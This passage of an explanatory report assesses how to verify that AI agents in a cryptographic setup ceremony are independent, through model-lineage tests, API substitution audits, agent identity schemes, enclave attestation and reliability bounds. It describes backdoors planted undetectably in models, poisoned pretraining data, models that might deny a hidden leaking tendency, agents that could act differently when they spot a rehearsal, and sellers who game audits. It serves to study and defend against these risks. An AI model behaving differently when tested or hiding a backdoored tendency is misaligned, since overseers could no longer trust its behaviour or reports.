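Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that querying a model for 64 million tokens would cost $179.20 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Some interfaces return text without probabilities, but a tester can estimate them from the answers. Doing this with three million prompts and one answer to each gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

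The training data are harder to obtain because many developers keep them secret, either to avoid copyright claims or to protect a competitive advantage. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. But each test covers only one training run, so an organiser who wants to know whether two closed models share an ancestor would have to ask every developer whose model might be that ancestor. The near-twins would again appear unrelated, because their developers shuffled the shared data separately.

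The developer also needs to be able to query the model, because a ceremony's transcript contains encoded numbers, not prose she could test. If an agent has published text elsewhere, one version of the method searches that text for phrases from her model's training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but she has to retrain several copies of her model on reshuffled data.

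### Which model is behind a paid interface

Many operators rent a model through an interface that returns only text. The seller may have substituted a cheaper model, so two agents with different model names can be running the same one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. They sent a set of questions to each of 24 interfaces and looked for the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. The "GPT-5" sold by two of the resellers matched the same small open-weight model, GLM-4-9B. At each of these two resellers, the interfaces sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash both matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a customer who bought both to get two different models would probably have got the same model twice.

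A match is strong evidence but not proof. When the researchers tried the method on interfaces whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. They also warn that an interface that passes today may serve a different model tomorrow. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes a similar problem with gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account. Customers cannot see how a gateway routes their requests or selects a model.

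Some sellers may substitute only a fraction of the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this that compares each answer with the claimed model's own expectations. For every token, let s be how surprising the claimed model finds it, H the average surprise it expects at that point, and σ² the variance of that surprise. The answer's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

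If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero and exceed 3 only about once in 740 answers. But honest sellers use different temperatures and other settings, which make all their answers more or less surprising. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero before counting the scores above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce. In the trials, with 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

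An audit of 200 answers cost less than 16 cents in fees. Across 26 honest interfaces, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An earlier method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected the main substitutes at that rate in short-answer trials under the same conditions.

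The test was weak at detecting substitutes closely related to the claimed model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even if the substitute wrote a quarter of them. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out GPT-5 and other closed models.

Private instructions cause the opposite error. One seller adds its own instructions to every request, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Nearly all ceremony agents would have private instructions from their operators, so this error could be common. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid it by looking at which tools an agent chooses instead of how it writes. The method detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs of models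 tested.

A dishonest operator can also prepare for the audit. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe sellers who recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model. They also found that asking a model its name is unreliable, since an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer. A ceremony contribution may involve only a few requests, and an audit of 200 other requests cannot show which model answered those few.

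Another limitation is that these tests look for any difference from the claimed model, whereas the organiser wants to know whether two models are unrelated. Companies often save money by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that the right kind of question can reveal such a copy. If a copy writes a fraction ε of the answers and each of its answers reveals it with probability q, the tester needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) questions to keep the chance of missing it below δ. In one experiment q was 0.42, so for a copy that wrote a tenth of the answers, about 72 questions would keep that chance below 5%. But a model and its rounded copy share nearly all their tendencies, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent participants just because a test can tell them apart.

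The audits are more useful for confirming which model an agent runs. If one agent passes an audit as Qwen3.8-27B and another as Gemma-4-31B, the two models that Mei and colleagues studied, the organiser can download both sets of weights and compare them directly.

### Who controls an agent

None of these tests identifies an agent's operator, because different people can run the same model and one person can run several. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the web still had no common way to establish who owns an agent or who is responsible for its actions.

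Several groups are working on ways to verify AI agents. One proposal, DNSid, would tie each agent to an existing internet domain name and back the link with cryptographic proof. Innovation Labs, part of a company that runs domain-name registries, has submitted it to the internet's main standards body. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, has joined the group's advisory council. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists other organisations building ways to verify agents or have a human approve their actions, including GLEIF, which oversees an international system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless sign-in.

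Most such schemes rely on signed credentials. An issuer checks some fact about an agent's owner and signs a statement linking that fact to the agent's key. The agent then uses the key to show that the statement is about itself. An observer learns which issuer vouched for the agent, and perhaps the owner's name or domain.

Linking each agent to a domain name or company does not show that two agents have different controllers. One person can own a hundred domain names, and one company can set up a hundred subsidiaries. A registry that records parent companies, as GLEIF's does, provides a better test, because an organiser can reject two participants with the same parent. But someone other than the owner can also control a participant. In the Ronin theft, Axie DAO and Sky Mavis were separate organisations, and accurate credentials would have shown this, but an old permission still let one sign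 for the other. Proof of personhood limits how many credentials each person can hold, but it cannot rule out one participant having permission to sign for another either.

Records of delegated authority might have revealed that permission. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on tracing who had authorised an agent's actions, held at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Such records could show an organiser that two agents take orders from the same company, but only if the company uses the system honestly, since a conspirator would give instructions outside it.

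Flanagan also notes that engineers have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. Neither kind of credential would show how many operators there are, because a thousand instances would share one software credential, while instance credentials would make one operator's thousand agents look separate. An agent can also prove that it has permission to do something without revealing who gave the permission, which protects privacy but prevents the organiser from comparing who authorised each agent.

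An agent's requests can reveal its owner's illness, job search or finances, and Flanagan worries that shared identifiers would let different services combine this information. An organiser who wants to detect common control needs to link agents to their owners, which a privacy-preserving scheme tries to prevent. Pseudonyms that work only within one ceremony would be a reasonable compromise, but the organiser would then have to trust the issuer to give each owner only one.

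### What a chip can attest

Attestation provides evidence about machines and the software on them. A chip signs a statement about what it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the maker's key. In a setup ceremony, this could work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the client's source code and the hash that a reproducible build of it should have.
2. A participant's processor loads the client into an enclave, a protected area of memory that it encrypts and that other programs on the computer are not supposed to be able to read.
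3. The client draws the secret number inside the enclave, updates the list, erases the number and releases only the new list and its proof.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes of the client and the new list.

Without the hash of the list, a participant could run the approved client for show and make the actual contribution with another program.

An attestation would be much better evidence of deletion than a participant's word. Wang and colleagues are right that cryptography cannot in general prove that nobody kept a copy, and attestation does not change this. Instead of asking whether the participant deleted the secret, we have to ask whether the published code ever releases it and whether the chip blocks all other access to it. Anyone can investigate the first question by reading the code.

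Attestation could also reduce the risk of many agents sharing a model, because an agent cannot leak a secret that the enclave keeps from it. A thousand copies of an untrustworthy model could then make honest contributions, but the honesty of all those contributions would depend on the client and the chips instead of the model.

If the model has to handle the secret, the chip can attest to the weights as well. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware as a way for companies to prove which model they are running, though it works only if the companies adopt it. A hash of the weights shows only whether two files are identical. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so two agents with different hashes may be running nearly the same model. An organiser would still need to test whether the models share ancestry. In principle, an enclave could run that test on two companies'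 secret weights and publish only the result.

Some attestations identify the individual chip, so an organiser could accept only one contribution per chip and be fairly sure that each came from a different machine. But she would not know who owned or rented the machines, and one person with enough money could rent them all.

Intel and AMD supply most of the server processors with these features, and Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips. If a ceremony required attestation, a flaw at one maker could undermine the evidence for every participant who used its products. The flaw would not in itself expose their secrets, since a participant who deleted her number is safe even if her attestation is worthless. A shared source of random numbers is a greater danger. Code in an enclave cannot rely on the operating system, which an attacker may control, so it often takes its random numbers straight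 from the processor. A fault in the chip could then give every participant who uses it a weak secret, as AMD's faulty instruction could have done.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on enclaves. Each requires physical access to the server so that the attacker can insert inexpensive hardware between the processor and its memory. Together, the attacks affected Intel and AMD server processors, and some of the researchers recovered the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing but false statement that an approved program is running in an enclave.

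Chip makers generally treat attacks of this kind as outside what enclaves are meant to prevent. That may be acceptable to a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears remote attackers. In a ceremony, however, the person with physical access is often the participant whom the attestation is supposed to constrain. A dishonest participant could extract the key from her own machine, keep her secret and publish a valid attestation that she had deleted it.

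Organisers could require participants to use machines in data centres that the participants cannot enter. The data-centre company would then have physical access to all of its customers' machines, so it would become another shared supplier. Spreading the machines across several companies would help, as would accepting chips from several makers. A maker can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but by then a false contribution made with the key may already be part of the parameters.

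A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model or program ran correctly without relying on the chip's signature. Cai and colleagues consider that such proofs currently require too much computation for large language models. Such a proof would not prove deletion either, because someone who runs a program correctly can still copy its memory. Some proof systems themselves need parameters from a setup ceremony.

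### Claims that an organiser can check

The table lists the claims that these methods can support and the people who are able to check them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can check it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models have no common ancestor | Both sets of weights | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise an auditor whom both developers admit | Similar training data, distillation and new kinds of disguise |
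| A closed model does not descend from a particular training run | The order of that run's data and millions of tokens of queries | The run's developer, or anyone who receives part of the data order | Descent from any other run, and separate training on the same data |
| A paid interface serves the model it names | A few hundred answers and, for the most sensitive test, the model's weights | Any customer | Close relatives of the model, and requests outside the audit |
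| Two agents have different controllers | Verified owners, company ownership records and records of delegated authority | Credential issuers, registries and investigators | Secret agreements, hired participants and forgotten permissions |
| Two agents run on different machines | Attestations that identify each chip | Anyone with the makers' public keys | Who owns, rents or can physically reach the machines |
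| The client never released the secret | An attestation tied to the contribution, and a reproducible build | Anyone who can read and rebuild the client | Physical attacks, chip flaws and weak random numbers |

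## Whether independence can be established at all

A group of agents could pass every check in that table and still share a weakness nobody thought to look for. Some sceptics would argue that no amount of testing can prove independence, and others that whoever certifies independence becomes a common cause.

### Why testing cannot prove independence

The argument about testing runs like this:

1. To show that two systems fail independently, a tester has to know how they behave on every input they might meet.
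2. She can try only a sample.
3. Two systems can look independent on the whole sample and still share a response to a rare input outside it.
4. Testing can therefore reveal dependence but never rule it out.

Premise 2 is true of almost any program. A client that reads a single 256-bit number has more possible inputs than anyone could try.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives an example that supports premise 3. Suppose several programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But suppose a shared flaw makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent when joint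 failures were a thousand times as common as independence would imply.

Knight and Leveson could detect dependence because their programs failed often enough for them to observe failures occurring together. For extremely reliable software, Butler and Finelli write, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They also show how much estimates of reliability depend on assuming independence. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

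Someone may also have planted the rare response deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no feasible test would find. For some simple networks, even a full inspection of the weights would not reveal it, though this stronger result does not cover large language models. Two developers could also acquire the same hidden response by accident. Most training text comes from huge web crawls, which are the hardest data to vet, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

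Goldwasser and Shafer (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes disarm a hidden response without finding it. In a simple example of the idea behind their methods, a program is supposed to calculate 3x modulo 11 but gives a wrong answer at x = 7, the secret trigger. To get the value at 7, the user picks a random number, say 5, and asks for the values at 5 and at 7 + 5 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The program returns 4 and 3, and the user subtracts to get 3 − 4, or 10 modulo 11, which is the right answer, without running the program on the trigger. This works only for tasks with enough mathematical structure to recover one answer from others, and deleting a secret is not such a task.

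### How many trials a bound needs

Testing can still put an upper bound on the rate of joint failures. If they occur in a fraction p of trials, then n separate trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n representative trials without a joint failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that the drug is harmless.

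A bound of one in a million therefore takes three million trials, far more than the number of real ceremonies that have been held. Even if someone could establish that forty ceremonies had all kept their secrets, the bound would be about 7%.

Rehearsals are more promising. The tester owns the machines, so she can search them for copies of the secrets, which observers of a real ceremony cannot do. Three million rehearsals with twelve agents each would take 36 million turns. At two minutes a turn, with a thousand turns running at once, they would finish in 50 days. Butler and Finelli faced a much harder problem because they wanted a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With ten copies of the system on test, they would have waited about 114,000 years for a single failure.

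The rehearsals also have to differ from one another. If the tester runs 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, and the outcome depends only on the prompt, she has effectively run 1,000 trials and her bound is three in a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that treating related tests as independent sometimes makes little difference but can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. A system with no failures can even deserve less confidence than one with some, possibly because tests that repeat one another would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

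None of this applies to an input that an attacker chooses. Suppose a group of agents all leak their secrets when they read one particular 64-bit code. Three million random codes would include it about one time in six trillion, but an attacker who knows the code needs to send it only once. Rehearsals would also be unrepresentative if the agents could tell them from a real ceremony.

### A bound without independence

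The sceptic is right that testing cannot prove independence, but a one-honest guarantee does not require it. Each participant only needs some chance of being honest even if all the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is always at least d, all N participants fail with probability at most (1 − d)^N. Bringing this bound below one in a million takes 132 participants if d = 0.1 and 1,375 if d = 0.01.

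The difficulty is that the next participant's chance of being honest must hold up even after many others have failed. In the earlier example, a common cause makes everyone fail in one ceremony in a thousand, and participants otherwise fail half the time. After ten failures, the eleventh participant still has a 25% chance of being honest. After twenty, the next one's chance is about 1 in 2,100, because twenty failures in a row are strong evidence that the common cause is present.

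Engineers can sometimes bound the probability of joint failure by making one component very simple. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) studies pairs of safety systems in which either one is enough to prevent an accident. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has such a pair, a computerised system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. The simple system might have no design faults, a claim that engineers can support with mathematical proofs as well as tests.

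Let a be the probability that the complex system fails when needed, and b the probability that the simple system has any design fault. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that if the simple system has a fault, it fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most a × b, even if their failures are far from independent. At Sizewell, the complex system had to achieve a = 0.001. If b were 0.01, the probability that both fail would be at most one in 100,000.

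The proof treats a and b as known numbers. An assessor who is unsure of both may have to treat them as linked, for example because one mistaken specification could have caused faults in both systems. If an attacker can create conditions in which the complex system always fails, a becomes 1 and the bound is just b.

The closest equivalent in a ceremony is a participant with dice, an isolated computer and a client short enough to prove correct. Her computer is still too complex for anyone to prove her whole setup correct.

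### Who certifies the certifiers

The objection about certifiers has four steps:

1. Outsiders cannot see for themselves whether participants are independent, so they rely on a certifier, such as a chip maker, a credential issuer or an auditor.
2. If the certifier is mistaken or dishonest, all the participants it approved may fail together.
3. The certifier is therefore a common cause.
4. Checking the certifier requires another certifier, who is a common cause too, and so on.

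Douceur's finding that large groups of strangers need a central authority supports premise 1, but the premise is too broad because anyone can compare two sets of public weights or rebuild a published client.

Premise 2 is wrong because a false certificate does not imply a failed participant. If an auditor carelessly approves ten participants who were honest anyway, their secrets are still safe. A certifier belongs in a cut set only if it can make participants fail or invent them. A chip maker can make them fail if its generator draws their secrets, and a credential issuer can invent them. Organisers can therefore reduce the problem by separating certification from these other roles. For example, a participant whose chip attests to her client could get her randomness from another source.

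Premise 4 is sometimes correct. In some of the attacks Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer plants a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. One remedy they suggest is to get those numbers from a group of servers, "not all of which are dishonest". An organiser certifying one participant's model this way would rely on a second one-honest guarantee.

Requiring several certifiers raises the number that have to fail. Web browsers already do this with the public logs that record websites' identity certificates so that people can notice false ones. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* rules require a certificate that carries its own log receipts to have them from at least two different log operators. O'Brien (2022) announced this rule in *Chrome CT Policy Update* for certificates issued on or after 15 April 2022. Previously, one receipt had to come from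 Google's own log.

Two operators can still fail from a common cause. Before the change, the web security company Hardenize noted that most logs ran the same code, so one critical flaw could compromise several of them. It also worried that operators in one country could all face the same legal order.

Certifiers who use similar methods can also share a blind spot. The EUCLEAK flaw in chip maker Infineon's cryptographic library allows someone with physical access to a security chip to extract its signing key. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it only about one time in 4,600. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products then needed new certificates from Germany's federal security office.

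The chain of certifiers can also end with someone the user already has to trust. Chrome's developers decide which log operators count as different, but anyone who browses with Chrome already depends on them to display every page correctly. Similarly, people who use a digital currency already depend on the developers of its software, so they take on less additional risk if those developers vouch for the ceremony than if a stranger does.

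### Taking part oneself

A person who contributes to a ceremony needs to trust only her own contribution, so she can ignore certificates about everyone else. Before Zcash's ceremony in 2016, Todd discussed working with Michael Perklin, who had already bought his offline computer. Todd declined because, if that computer had a backdoor, having Todd as a witness would add nothing. Zooko Wilcox agreed that Todd would not want to have to say he "relied on Perklin's claims about what he had done".

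This assurance cannot be passed on to others. Todd told his readers that he could not prove to a third party that the six participants had not colluded, and that anyone who did not trust him should stop reading. His own assurance was also incomplete, because he had not checked the program he ran.

An AI agent is in a weaker position than Todd, who knew that his laptop had no wireless adapter because he had removed it himself. An agent learns about its machine only from data that the machine supplies, and whoever controls the machine can forge that data. The agent can request an attestation from the chip, but it has to run a program to check the signature, and the machine's owner could fake the result. The agent also could not tell whether the company that serves its model had copied the secret.

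The agent's weights are an even harder problem. An agent usually cannot read them, and work by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that reading them might not be enough. Any report a model gives about itself comes from the same weights, so a model with a hidden tendency to leak might sincerely deny having one. People cannot inspect their own brains either, but someone who rolls dice alone knows whether she wrote down the numbers.

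An AI participant can therefore be sure of its contribution only if it trusts its machine and weights. But if the agent only starts a client that its owner has checked and runs on her own computer, she has the same assurance as if she had contributed by hand.

### Different suppliers at every layer

For people who did not take part, the practical question is how to choose participants so that no single cause, or small group of causes, affects every participant.

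Using different suppliers helps, even though it does not make failures independent. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. That improvement is small, but none of the eleven accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million test inputs, so a group with one program from each of the five systems would always have included a right answer. Nobody could have known in advance which system would supply it, which is a good reason to include them all.

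Beekhuizen and Van Epps describe a special contribution to Ethereum's ceremony made with srsly, an iOS client whose developer wrote both the program and its elliptic-curve library in Swift. This participant differed from the others at several layers. Adding a participant like this protects against more shared causes of failure than adding another thousand visitors to the official web page.

Mixing people and AI agents also helps, because a tendency in a model's weights does not affect a person, and a bribe that tempts a person may not tempt an agent. But people and agents can still share a client, a chip or a misleading set of instructions. If a person asks an AI assistant how to delete her secret, the assistant's model also becomes a possible cause of her failure.

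Because secrets that a model invents can be easy to guess, agents should get theirs from outside the model, preferably from different sources.

Organisers could also choose models that differ measurably from one another. In their September 2026 study, Tieman and Markou used their compression measure to score all 501,942 possible groups of five models. They picked the 200 most diverse groups and compared them with random groups of similar ability.

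| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a pair's diversity and its shared wrong answers | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |
| Change in agreement on one wrong answer when all five are wrong (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement) | −0.040 | −0.092 to +0.011 |
| The same change, among groups whose answers differ in meaning by similar amounts | −0.017 | −0.039 to +0.004 |
| Change in questions that all five get wrong, per 100 | −0.39 | −0.72 to −0.05 |
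| Change in wrong majority answers, per 100 | −1.26 | −2.17 to −0.35 |

Both intervals for agreement on one wrong answer include zero, so selection may have had no effect on it. Selection most clearly improved majority votes, where wrong answers fell from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100. A one-honest guarantee depends more on how many questions all five models get wrong, and selection reduced that number by about four in a thousand. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong majority answers than choosing them by compression.

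Tieman and Markou suggest that the effects are modest partly because there was little diversity to choose from, even among 20 providers. They tested answers to benchmark questions and left tests of agents with tools to future work. Selecting models this way is easy because it needs only their responses, but there is no evidence yet that it makes agents less likely to leak secrets together.

### A ceremony with twelve participants

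Suppose a ceremony has eleven AI agents and one person, Grace. Eight agents descend from one base model, two from a second and one from a third. Each participant has a different operator, but all twelve use one of two clients and run the same operating system, which supplies their random numbers.

| Participants | Model or person | Client | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents | Model A | Client 1 | System 1 |
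| 2 agents | Model B | Client 1 | System 1 |
| 1 agent | Model C | Client 2 | System 1 |
| Grace | Grace | Client 2 | System 1 |

A participant fails if anything in her row fails. The agents control their computers, so a bad tendency in a base model makes every agent derived from it fail. The smallest cut, or smallest set of failures that makes every participant fail, contains only the failure of System 1's random number generator.

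The next table lists five improvements, each added to the ones before. To calculate the risks, we assume that Grace and every model, client and generator each fail independently with probability 0.01. We leave out the agents' operators because including them would not change the size of any smallest cut.

| Improvement | Size of smallest cut | One such cut | Risk that all twelve fail |
|---|---|---|---|
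| None | 1 | System 1 | 1 in 99 |
| Grace mixes dice rolls into her secret | 2 | System 1, Grace | 1 in 3,300 |
| Grace switches to Client 3 | 2 | System 1, Grace | 1 in 4,900 |
| Model B's agents move to System 2 | 3 | Client 1, System 1, Grace | 1 in 101,000 |
| Model B's agents switch to Client 4 | 3 | System 1, Model B, Grace | 1 in 163,000 |
| Model C's agent moves to System 3 | 4 | Models A, B and C, Grace | 1 in 1.9 million |

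Grace's dice reduce the risk more than any other single change because they leave at least one participant who does not depend on System 1. Her new client reduces the risk slightly, because the failure of Clients 1 and 2 together would no longer defeat everyone. The smallest cut still contains only two failures, since a failure of System 1 and a mistake by Grace would together defeat everyone.

Removing seven of Model A's eight agents would not change any number in the table. Counting all eight as one is somewhat too strict, because different fine-tuning or instructions might protect one agent from a tendency that makes the others fail. But the organisers would need evidence of that before counting the agents separately.

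With three base models and one person, the smallest cut can have at most four members. The organisers could raise it to five by inviting a second person or an agent from a fourth base model, provided the newcomer has a separate client and source of randomness. Alternatively, they could keep the secrets from the agents by letting them only start clients whose memory they cannot read. The models could then be removed from the table, and Model A's eight agents could count separately if they used different clients and generators.

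All these figures depend on the list of causes being complete. If the four clients used the same cryptographic library, a flaw in it could defeat all twelve participants, and the smallest cut would again have one member. More generally, if there were a one in a thousand chance of some unlisted cause defeating everyone, the risk after all five improvements would be about one in a thousand instead of one in 1.9 million. The organisers would need about 3,000 representative rehearsals, with at least one participant staying honest in each, to show by testing that such a cause is no more common than that.
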